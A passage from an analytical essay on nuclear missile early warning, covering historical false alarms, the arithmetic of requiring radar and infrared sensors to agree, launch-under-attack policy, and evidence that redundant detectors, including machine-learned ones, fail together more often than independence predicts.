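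The fourth conference concerned real missiles. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Because the missiles were real, checking whether a second sensor also detected them could not have resolved the alarm. Officers needed a better estimate of where that missile was going.

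The record after 1980 was probably worse than it looks. Marsh states that no false alarms had occurred since then, but in 1985 GAO found that NORAD was still reporting false events despite its repairs. Marsh and GAO may have been counting different things, since Marsh uses "false alarm" only for a display of missiles heading for territory that the United States defends.

### A real rocket that resembled a missile

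The alarm of 25 January 1995 is the closest of the five to a detector encountering an unfamiliar object. Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Research launches from the island were common, but this rocket had an unusual configuration. Russian radars tracked it but showed only that its height and speed resembled those of an American Trident, a submarine-launched nuclear missile.

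Forden and colleagues reconstructed how the rocket came to resemble a Trident missile. It dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect them. Its third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but then coasted up into view, following the rest of the rocket at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's first stage follows the missile. The fourth stage then climbed much as a Trident does on its second stage, and the rocket ejected its nose cone at a similar height and speed. Forden and colleagues think the radars' computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at this combination.

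The computers were presumably applying rules that engineers had written, but an outdated machine-learning detector could make the same mistake. The 1995 alarm did not test how the Russian system would have handled the opposite error, in which a detector classifies a new missile as harmless.

Petrov's reasoning from 1983 was less useful here, because launching a single missile could have been a sensible way to begin an attack. Although the rocket was heading away from Russia, it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high on that path could have blinded the Russian radars just before a larger attack.

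The second kind of sensor probably helped here. In 1995 Russia still had enough infrared satellites to watch the American missile fields around the clock, and Western analysts believe the satellites showed that no land-based missiles had been launched. That made a large attack from the United States itself very unlikely. But the satellites could not reliably detect Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic or Pacific, so they could not rule out an attack from there.

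Russian leaders, including President Boris Yeltsin, reportedly went on tracking the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. By then it was near the top of its path, planned for 1,383 km at nearly 12 minutes after launch (Postol, 2022, *A Route to Armageddon*). Infrared data therefore seem to have ruled out a larger attack that the rocket might have preceded, and longer tracking by the same radars seems to have shown that the rocket itself was not a threat. Russia has never released an official account, so this remains a reconstruction. Russian experts have cited the outcome as proof that their system works, while some Western analysts regard it as a near failure.

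The satellites helped by detecting no missiles elsewhere. A satellite watching Andøya would have detected the plume of a real rocket motor. Radar and infrared would have correctly agreed that a rocket was rising, which might have made the mistaken identification more convincing. An accurate launch point would have helped, since Tridents are not launched from islands, but that depends on how precisely the satellite can measure position, not on its ability to sense heat. Two kinds of sensor are good at distinguishing rockets from the Moon, sunlight and computer faults, but much less reliable for telling one rocket from another, which is the harder task when a missile is new.

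### When the second sensor cannot look

Five years after the Norwegian launch, Russia would have had much less to check a radar alarm against. Forden and colleagues report that most of its warning satellites had failed or were drifting out of control. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rest could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. Only one geostationary warning satellite was still working. Russia had also lost a radar station in Latvia that was meant to cover the Atlantic, and had a gap in its radar coverage towards the Pacific. Neither kind of sensor was available to detect a submarine attack from some directions.

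Russia later began to replace the satellites. In October 2022, Postol listed four active satellites of a new type, Tundra, launched between 2015 and 2020. Postol concluded from their orbits that they still viewed the Earth at a grazing angle, and that Russia had given up on using such satellites to watch for launches more globally. Postol estimated that Russian leaders would have only seven or eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine attack. Three Russian experts whom Postol quotes, two of them retired generals, had responded to earlier criticism by saying that a new satellite system was on its way and that Russia could detect an attack in time. A system of so few satellites can change a lot in four years, so the 2022 list is a poor guide to Russia's coverage in 2026.

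These gaps matter because most of the checks described above relied on a sensor that showed nothing. In November 1979 the blank displays were strong evidence that no attack was under way, because Brown could confirm that the satellites and radars were working and would have detected the attack shown on the warning screen. A blank display from a satellite that cannot view the ocean is no evidence about whether a missile was launched from there. An outdated detector that rejects a new missile's track creates the same kind of gap, even in a system with full coverage.

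After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers have good reason to treat an alarm as false when the other sensors show nothing. Brown was already worried about this in June 1980, when he told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. The controllers had quickly recognised the erroneous data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater questioned whether they could have dealt with a real attack that arrived while they were still searching for the source of the error.

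## Which errors does a second sensor reduce, and which does it increase?

Requiring a second sensor to agree reduces false confirmations but increases the share of real attacks that go unconfirmed. Radar can therefore protect attack warning from an outdated infrared detector that raises false alarms, but not from one that overlooks missiles. The arithmetic below assumes that the two sensors err independently. If they tend to make the same false reports, false confirmations will be more common than calculated.

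### Two rules for combining reports

Suppose the infrared detector reports a harmless event as an attack with probability *f*₁ and misses a real attack with probability *m*₁. The corresponding probabilities for radar are *f*₂ and *m*₂.

If both sensors must report, a harmless event leads to a false confirmation only when both get it wrong:

false confirmation = *f*₁ × *f*₂

A real attack receives confirmation only if both sensors detect it, which happens with probability (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂). Otherwise, confirmation is missing:

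missing confirmation = 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) = *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁ × *m*₂

The last term stops attacks that both sensors miss from counting twice.

If a report from either sensor is enough for confirmation, the chance of false confirmation becomes *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁ × *f*₂, because either sensor can cause one alone. The chance of failing to confirm a real attack falls to *m*₁ × *m*₂, because both sensors have to miss it.

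Suppose each sensor reports 1% of harmless events as attacks and misses 2% of real attacks, and that their errors are independent. If confirmation requires both reports, 0.01% of harmless events are falsely confirmed, a hundredth of the rate for one sensor. But 3.96% of real attacks go unconfirmed, nearly twice the rate for one sensor. If either report is enough, 1.99% of harmless events are falsely confirmed and 0.04% of real attacks are missed.

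Dual phenomenology is appealing in large part because it very rarely confirms a false alarm. In a 1970s study quoted by the National Security Archive, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas called the probability of correlated false alarms from two systems measuring different phenomena "infinitesimal". That may be right if the errors are independent, but the estimate doesn't cover real attacks that only one system detects.

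Turner (1969) worked through the same trade-off for three hypothetical warning systems in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. Each system had a 95% chance of warning of a real attack and gave two false warnings a year.

| Rule | Chance of warning of a real attack | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
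| Any one of three | 99.99% | One every two months |
| Two of three | 99.27% | One in 31 years |
| All three | 85.74% | One in 24,000 years |

The false-warning figures assume a somewhat looser standard for corroborating reports than for the initial one, while the figures for the chance of warning assume the same standard for all reports. Turner preferred the two-of-three rule but cautioned that this preference depended on many assumptions, including independence.

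### When one detector goes stale

Now suppose another country fields a new type of missile, and the outdated infrared detector misses 30% of attacks that use it. The radar still misses only 2%. If both sensors must report an attack to confirm it, the share of these attacks that go unconfirmed rises to 31.4%. Improving the radar would hardly help, because even if it never missed an attack, 30% would still go unconfirmed.

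If the infrared detector instead reports 30% of harmless events as attacks, the chance of false confirmation is 0.3%. That is 30 times the rate with two healthy detectors, but less than a third of the rate for a healthy sensor working alone.

| Condition of the infrared detector | Both must report: false | Both must report: missing | Either is enough: false | Either is enough: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
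| Healthy | 0.01% | 3.96% | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Misses 30% of attacks | 0.01% | 31.4% | 1.99% | 0.6% |
| Reports 30% of harmless events | 0.3% | 3.96% | 30.7% | 0.04% |

Even if the infrared detector reported every event as an attack, the radar would limit false confirmations to 1%. But if the infrared detector never reported an attack, no attack would be confirmed, however good the radar was.

The second kind of failure is a realistic concern for machine-learning detectors. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) warn that a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify a new North Korean one. They also expect operators to overestimate such a system, because attacks are so rare that it will almost always be right when it reports none. Years of correct "no attack" reports would build trust in a detector without testing whether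 it can recognise the new missile.

Many proposals for AI in early warning focus on false alarms, which the second sensor already makes rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests comparing a suspected launch with known missile signatures to judge whether the warning is credible. A new missile would have no matching signature, so this check could make a real launch seem less credible. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm that could produce arguments that an alert is false. It suggests training the algorithm on past false alerts, which are plentiful, but there have been no real nuclear missile attacks to include in the data.

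A filter that can reject an infrared track adds another condition to the rule that both sensors must report. If the filter wrongly rejects 3.6% of real tracks, the chance of missing confirmation in the example rises from 3.96% to 7.4%, even when both sensors are working normally. The filter's clean test could have failed to detect a rate of wrongful rejection that high.

### Does a larger attack solve the problem?

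A detector that misses 30% of missiles may miss a smaller share of attacks. Turner considered an attack of 20 missiles within five minutes and a system that warns once it has detected 11 of them. If the system had a 70% chance of detecting each missile, it would warn of about 95% of such attacks.

This calculation assumes that the detector has a separate chance to be right about each missile. But a stale detector may well make the same mistake about every missile of the new type. If all 20 are of that type and the detector always rejects it, launching more of them doesn't make detection more likely. If ten are new and ten familiar, the count cannot reach 11, even if the detector recognises every familiar missile.

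Lowering the threshold for corroboration would help in some cases. Turner pointed out that a corroborating system can use a looser standard than the one that gives the first warning. With a threshold of eight detections, the chance that all three systems would confirm an attack rose from 85.74% to 99.6%. In the mixed attack, this threshold would give the infrared system about a 38% chance of corroborating a radar warning. The infrared system would still have no chance if all the missiles were new and the detector rejected them all.

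Turner also described a "check-back" rule, which seems better suited to a stale filter. When one system gives a warning, staff or software would search earlier data from a system that should normally have reported first. After a radar report, they would search the infrared data for the missed launch, including tracks that the filter had rejected. This could recover the launch if the ground system had kept the track, but it would take time.

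When both detectors work properly, a radar report without an infrared report is only about twice as likely in a real attack as in a harmless event. If the infrared detector is outdated and misses 30% of attacks, the same combination is about 30 times as likely in a real attack. Officers who don't know the detector is outdated would therefore give the radar report far too little weight. Even with an outdated infrared detector, this combination would be much weaker evidence than reports from two properly working sensors, which are about 9,600 times as likely in a real attack.

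A third independent sensor would give more balanced protection against missed attacks and false confirmation. Suppose it had the same healthy error rates as the radar, and any two reports counted as confirmation. If the outdated infrared detector missed 30% of attacks, only 1.2% of attacks would go unconfirmed. If it instead reported 30% of harmless events as attacks, 0.6% of those events would be falsely confirmed. But it is hard to find a third sensor that relies on different physics and reports in time. A second infrared satellite would not qualify because it relies on the same physics. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions rely on different physics, and Strategic Command's instruction includes a procedure for reporting detonations, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*. In most attacks, though, these sensors would have nothing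 to report until the first warhead exploded.

### How bad is a missing confirmation?

A missing confirmation matters much more if the United States needs to launch before the first explosion than if the president intends to wait for detonations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch under attack as carrying out the nuclear war plan after warning of an attack and "prior to first impact", as quoted by the National Security Archive. Under that policy, a confirmation that comes after impact is useless.

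In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies ranging from launch on impact to launch on warning. For each policy, they calculated the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability of being unable to respond. They treated these as the two kinds of error in a statistical test, so moving to an earlier launch means weighing one against the other.

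The case for waiting depends largely on how many weapons would survive. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos. They ran each of four scenarios 10,000 times and assumed that no Russian missile would fail. About 205 American missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles and hundreds more for bombers.

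A smaller force would also have fewer targets. Montoya and Kemp estimate that about 300 of the 400 missiles would have to cover Russia's own nuclear forces, which leaves 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, many of the nuclear targets would be empty silos and bases, and the surviving 102 missiles could cover the rest. Montoya and Kemp conclude that the United States should wait for a detonation, because only that can give confidence that the attack is nuclear. Even when infrared satellites and radars agree about a missile, they don't show whether its warhead is armed.

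The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review took a similar view of the weapons but kept the option to launch early. It said that the United States does not rely on launch under attack for a credible response, and that its forces "are postured to withstand an initial attack".

Launching early might also achieve less than its supporters hope. In a 1987 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), the physicist Richard Garwin argued that a Soviet Union that had struck first would have its remaining missiles ready and would fire them as soon as it detected the American launch, long before American missiles could reach them. According to the National Security Archive, William Odom made a related objection inside the White House in 1979, that the launch-under-attack option then in the war plan was aimed partly at silos that would already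 be empty.

Supporters of the option focus mainly on deterrence, meaning its effect on what an attacker expects to happen. In 1970 Harold Brown, later defence secretary, argued that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive, because the attacker's warheads might hit empty silos. Garwin also saw some deterrent value in launch under attack. A 1975 report by the research organisation RAND recommended developing the technical ability to launch, but argued that the survival of land-based missiles was not important enough to justify a commitment to do so.

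For anyone who wants that option, a late confirmation may be useless. RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. If the attacking missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, the president would have to decide by about minute 23. Confirmation by the Greenland radar ten minutes after liftoff would leave 13 minutes to assess the attack and decide. Waiting for the Massachusetts radar would leave just over three. Turner noted in 1969 that when two systems must agree, speeding up the faster one saves no time.

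The strongest reason to worry about waiting is that an attack could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation, or cut them off from the missile crews. Montoya and Kemp's simulations count surviving missiles, but those missiles can't be used to retaliate unless the order reaches their crews. A 1981 Pentagon report, described by the National Security Archive, considered a submarine attack on American command posts and communications. In its scenario, those systems came under attack only 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water, and the report found no way to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time.

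That finding is a problem for both sides of the dispute. If there is too little time to launch even when the sensors work, a missing confirmation makes little difference. But the same attack could also destroy the means of ordering retaliation later, so the submarines' survival would not be enough to guarantee it. The equipment has changed greatly since 1981, partly because the Reagan administration tried to fix this weakness, so the 3.5-minute figure is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

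Other governments may judge the risks of delay differently. Richter and Tom think China probably prefers technological protection against false alarms to political or regulatory safeguards that could slow a counterstrike. A Hudson Institute paper describes a more general tension between preventing deliberate nuclear use and preventing accidents, which makes it hard to agree on measures that help with only one.

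The evidence favours keeping the requirement for two reports, even when one detector is outdated. Suppose, as an illustration, that the rule determines the outcome of 100 harmless events a year and that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1%. If the infrared detector misses 30% of attacks, relying on the radar alone would avoid about 0.003 missing confirmations a year but add about one false confirmation a year. A missing confirmation would have to be more than 300 times as bad as a false one to justify the change. That is hard to believe, given how many American weapons would probably survive an attack.

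This is a reason to keep the rule, but updating the detector could still reduce missing confirmations without giving up the protection against false ones. People who want to launch before impact have the most reason to insist on an update, while those who would wait for a detonation can more easily tolerate an old detector.

### An order that can wait

Falcone and colleagues support a compromise called "decide under attack", which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD, had proposed. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike that forces would carry out only once more evidence arrived, such as reports from additional sensors or confirmation that a weapon had hit. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the order would still stand if the president died or lost contact.

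This would make a missing confirmation less harmful, because a detonation could replace the report that an outdated detector failed to give. It would also address part of the command problem that the 1981 report identified. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might make several systems show a convincing false attack at once, then cut communications before the president could cancel the order. They think the delay and other means of communication would reduce this risk.

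But if officers dismiss a radar report that infrared hasn't confirmed, no one will wake the president and there will be no delayed order to carry out. The proposal therefore works best if a report from either sensor is enough to start the process. In the earlier example, that would cut the share of new-type attacks that raise no warning from 31.4% to 0.6%.

American policy already allows some steps of this kind. Ronald Reagan's nuclear directive, as described by the National Security Archive, required forces to be ready to launch bombers on warning, because bombers can be recalled, but to avoid relying irrevocably on launching missiles on warning. Accepting either sensor's report would make alerts more frequent. If the outdated detector reported 30% of harmless events as attacks, the process would start for 30.7% of them.

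## Why might two different detectors fail together?

Radar and infrared detectors rely on different physics but can still fail on the same missile, because an unfamiliar missile may be hard for both to recognise. Their failures are correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. In that case, multiplying the two detectors' error rates underestimates the chance that both fail, sometimes by a large factor.

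Radar and infrared sensors supply measurements, and software decides whether those measurements come from a missile. Both detectors can fail together if the people who built the software for each had the same wrong idea of what a missile looks like. The sensors' different physics still prevents many other joint errors, since something that misleads a radar, as the Moon did in 1960, may not affect an infrared satellite.

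### When some missiles are hard for every detector

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why having different teams write programs to the same requirements does not guarantee that the programs fail independently. The same reasoning applies to detectors. Of all the detectors that competent teams might build for a task, some share, θ(*x*), would miss a given missile *x*. This share is near zero for missiles that are easy to detect and near one for those that are hard to detect.

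The model is generous to redundancy. For any particular missile, it treats misses by two detectors as independent, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all missiles then gives:

chance that both miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two detectors failed independently, the probability that both miss a missile would be the square of the average miss probability. The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one missile to another, adds to that figure unless every missile is equally hard to detect. Eckhardt and Lee thought such uniform difficulty unlikely in most applications.

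They illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but the same condition makes tails more likely for both.

The effect can be much larger for detectors. Suppose 95% of missiles are familiar and each detector misses 0.1% of them. The other 5% are novel types, and each detector misses 60% of those.

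miss rate of each detector = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1%

both miss, if independent = 0.031 × 0.031 ≈ 0.096%

both miss, according to the model = 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.6² ≈ 1.8%

About 97% of each detector's misses involve novel missile types. A missile that one detector misses is therefore very likely a novel type, and the other detector's chance of missing it rises from 3.1% to 58%. As a result, both detectors miss the same missile about 19 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

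If novel missiles were rarer, fewer missiles would get past both detectors, but the estimate that assumes independence would be even less accurate. If only 1% of missiles were novel, 0.36% of all missiles would get past both detectors. That is a fifth as many as before, but 74 times as many as there would be if the detectors failed independently.

Tests on familiar missiles alone would not reveal the problem. Each detector would miss one missile in a thousand, and both would miss one in a million, as expected if they failed independently.

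A single number can hide how much the overlap between two detectors' failures varies with the input. One such number is the shared-failure fraction β, the fraction of one detector's failures that also affect the other at the same moment and for the same reason. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this variation. In this example, the chance that the second detector shares a miss is 58% on average, but 0.1% for familiar missiles and 60% for novel ones.

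The same arithmetic applies to harmless events, where shared errors weaken the protection that requiring two reports is supposed to provide. Suppose 5% of harmless events are of an unfamiliar kind that each detector reports as an attack 60% of the time, and each detector also reports 0.1% of the familiar ones. Then 1.8% of harmless events lead to a false confirmation, instead of the 0.096% you would get by multiplying the two detectors' overall false-alarm rates. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is the sort of event that might lead both detectors to report an attack, because it was a real rocket.

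### Do different methods solve the problem?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population, so each input has a single level of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. A missile can then be hard for infrared detectors but easy for radar. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the resulting formula, which for these two sensors becomes:

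chance that both miss = (average infrared difficulty × average radar difficulty) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if missiles that are hard for infrared to detect also tend to be hard for radar. It is negative if those missiles tend to be easy for radar, and the two detectors then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the worked example, much depends on whether the same missiles are novel to both detectors. Suppose 5% of missiles are still novel to each detector, but not necessarily the same 5%.

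| Share of missiles novel to infrared that are also novel to radar | Neither detector reports | Only one reports | Confirmation missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Half | 0.90% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| One in 20 | 0.096% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| None | 0.006% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

By chance alone, one in 20 of the missiles that are novel to the infrared detector would also be novel to the radar detector. If half of them are, both detectors will miss the same missile about nine times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

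If the two detectors tend to miss the same missiles, slightly fewer missiles go unconfirmed, because the misses are concentrated on fewer of them. But it becomes much more likely that neither detector reports anything, which leaves officers with no warning to check.

Littlewood and colleagues think using different methods should usually help, even when failures remain positively correlated. For given miss rates, two detectors are less likely to miss the same missile if they have difficulty with different missiles than if they have difficulty with all the same ones. Pairing an infrared detector with radar is therefore likely to work better than pairing it with another infrared detector that is as reliable as the radar. This advantage could disappear if the radar detector were much less reliable.

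Counting on a negative correlation is much harder to justify. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in an experiment with ordinary independently written programs and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

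Engineers call a system functionally diverse when its parts use different inputs and principles, as when aircraft instruments estimate speed or altitude in different ways. Dual phenomenology is an example. Littlewood and colleagues accept that functional diversity helps against physical failures of sensors and transmission equipment, but say it does not guarantee independent failures when the fault is in the design of the processing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) reached the same view from a model of such systems in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, writing that claims of independence "seem rather unrealistic".

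For broken equipment and most natural events, radar and infrared probably come close to meeting Littlewood and Miller's condition. Sunlight on clouds, for example, is hard for an infrared detector but does not affect radar. The two may also meet the condition for a novel missile if the radar relies only on the missile's path, because an unfamiliar plume does not make a ballistic trajectory harder to calculate.

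Radar and infrared detectors are more likely to fail together if both rely on learned classifiers. A new motor under a familiar warhead might change the infrared plume without much affecting the radar return after burnout, but a completely new missile could have an unfamiliar heat signature, radar return and flight path.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same requirements, and the system uses the majority answer. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for an anti-missile problem without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections,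 decide whether they came from a threatening object, and signal whether to launch an interceptor.

Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed a case if any result was wrong.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases, a tenth as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

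Some of the mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer had limited precision. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others.

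Redundancy still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.07% for a single program and 0.004% for groups of three that decided by majority. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been only about 0.0001%.

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked their experiment. In the passages quoted in the reply, the critics complain that the programming process was casual and the testing inadequate, and conjecture that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cite their own experiment at UCLA, in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance but only one pair of identical faults.

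Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independent failures. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method similar to UCLA's. The researchers in that experiment, including one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

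The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame the correlation on careless students. Better development methods might still reduce the correlation, but neither side had compared methods on the same problem. The programs were short and all read the same data, whereas radar and infrared detectors receive different measurements. The experiment is good evidence that separate teams can make the same mistakes, but it doesn't show how often radar and infrared detectors would fail together.

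### Correlated errors in machine-learned systems

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They varied the language model, the tool that ran it and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs in different languages and from different AI systems failed on the same cases, and many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the written requirements.

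Voting reduced failures here too, from an average of 387 in a million cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But the AI systems wrote conventional programs, so this experiment is better evidence about shared requirements than about detectors that learn from data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is a closer match because it examines learned models' own answers. It reports that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

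A similar pattern could appear in missile detectors as they improve. Suppose engineers cut the miss rate of each detector in the earlier example from 5% to 0.1% for familiar missiles, but each still missed 60% of novel ones. Joint misses would fall from 2.0% to 1.8% of all missiles, but each detector would become less useful for catching the other's mistakes. If the first detector missed a missile, the chance that the second also missed it would rise from 26% to 58%, because most of the remaining misses would involve novel missiles.

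Language models all read the same kind of input, so self-driving cars, which use different kinds of sensors, are a better comparison. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran separate learned detectors on camera images and lidar data from the same street scenes. The pair loosely resembles infrared satellites and radar, because a camera only receives light, while lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance.

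Cao and colleagues recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. The percentages they give make it possible to calculate how often both detectors would have missed an object if their errors had been independent:

| Distance from the car | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
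| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The camera detector found 46% of all objects, but only 22% of those that the lidar detector missed. Distance explains part of this, because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But within every distance band, the two detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so other shared difficulties probably contributed too.

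These detectors miss so many objects that their joint miss rate could not have risen by anything near the factor of 19 in the missile example. Even if the camera had missed every object that lidar missed, the joint rate would have been only 39.8%. The observed rate of 31.2% is more than halfway from the 21.3% expected under independence to that limit.

The sensors did make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The camera detector alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, which are small, but only 2.9% of trucks. The results therefore support using both sensors, but they contradict the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent.

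Cao and colleagues' results are a poor basis for estimating how much the failures of missile detectors overlap, because they come from ordinary driving scenes and common objects such as cars and pedestrians. The study did not introduce a new type of object after training, which would be a closer test of what happens when two detectors become outdated.

### What could radar and infrared warning share?

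Several features of the warning system could make a missile hard for both detectors to detect, or spread one failure to both sensors. There is little public evidence for most of them. The table separates what sources document from what can only be reasonably inferred.

| Possible shared cause | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Common processing centre | One NORAD computer system displayed false radar and satellite reports in 1979 | That a similar weakness exists today |
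| Radars cued by satellites | Early warning radars help select objects for higher-resolution radars | That an infrared miss could make a warning radar miss the missile |
| Simultaneous updates | Engineers can update both kinds of software | That they update both at the same time or from the same data |
| Same contractor or labelling rules | Northrop developed the infrared filter, which learns from operational logs | That the radar classifier shares its developers or labels |
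| Common simulations | The Missile Defense Agency asked contractors about their work with simulated radar data | That the same simulations shape both detectors |
| One threat library | Both detectors depend on stored data | That the data come from one library |
| Same intelligence gap | Developers must add new weapons to the infrared training scenarios | That both detectors would lack the same missile |

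Two detectors might fail together because they share a processing centre, and this cause has the strongest historical evidence. In November 1979, test data reached NORAD's live display and caused a false alarm. Public documents do not show which computers handle both radar and infrared reports today.

Shared processing could also prevent one sensor from confirming the other's detection. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently for some local problems, such as sunlight blinding a camera while radar still measures distance. That assumption works less well for software faults that delay or corrupt data before a computer combines them. Calibration errors can also make sensors disagree about an object's location even though each appears to work normally. In missile warning, a similar error in position or timing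 could prevent two correct reports from matching.

If a radar relied on an infrared satellite to direct its search, a miss by the satellite could directly cause a miss by the radar. That seems unlikely for radars that routinely search for missiles themselves. It is a greater concern for higher-resolution radars that examine objects other sensors have selected. Even a radar that searches on its own might detect a faint object later, or not at all, without a satellite cue, but this is an inference, not a documented weakness.

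Simultaneous updates could introduce the same mistake into both detectors. The infrared filter and the radar classifier belong to separate Space Force and Missile Defense Agency programmes, which makes this less likely. But the detectors could go out of date together if both programmes last received data on new missiles at about the same time.

Using different contractors would probably help, but the experiments suggest it would not be enough. Knight and Leveson found shared faults in programs from two universities, and Ron and colleagues found joint failures among programs from different AI systems.

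Shared labelling rules could cause both detectors to fail even if different contractors built them. If operators wrongly logged a real missile test as false and that label entered the training data for both detectors, both would learn the same mistake. But no public source shows that the radar classifier receives the same labels as the infrared filter.

Infrared and radar detectors can fail together if they are trained on simulations that share a mistake, even though one senses heat and the other radio echoes. For example, if engineers overestimate how long a new missile's motor burns, the infrared detector will learn from a simulated plume that lasts too long, and the radar detector will learn from a simulated track with the wrong speed and height.

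A threat library is a collection of stored descriptions and simulations that engineers use to build and test detectors. Public evidence does not establish that radar and infrared detectors share one. Separate libraries would help if someone entered a missile's data incorrectly in one, but both could still contain errors from the same intelligence report.

An intelligence gap is the hardest cause to remove because it can affect detectors that share no contractor, computer or library. Two separate teams would both lack examples of a missile that nobody in their government knew existed. A foreign test might close the gap for the infrared detector first, since satellites can record launches far outside the view of American warning radars. Engineers could then update the infrared detector, but they could not update the radar classifier until someone obtained radar data or a good simulation. In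 the meantime, the radar's best protection would be to warn based on the missile's path without needing to recognise its type.

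## Which new missile types could mislead both infrared and radar?

Of the weapons that might mislead both kinds of sensor, only cruise missiles are likely to go undetected by both infrared satellites and warning radars. Most of the others need a large rocket to reach the United States from another continent, and a satellite can detect that rocket's plume even if the payload is completely new. For those weapons, a late radar report or a wrong label is more likely than a miss by both sensors.

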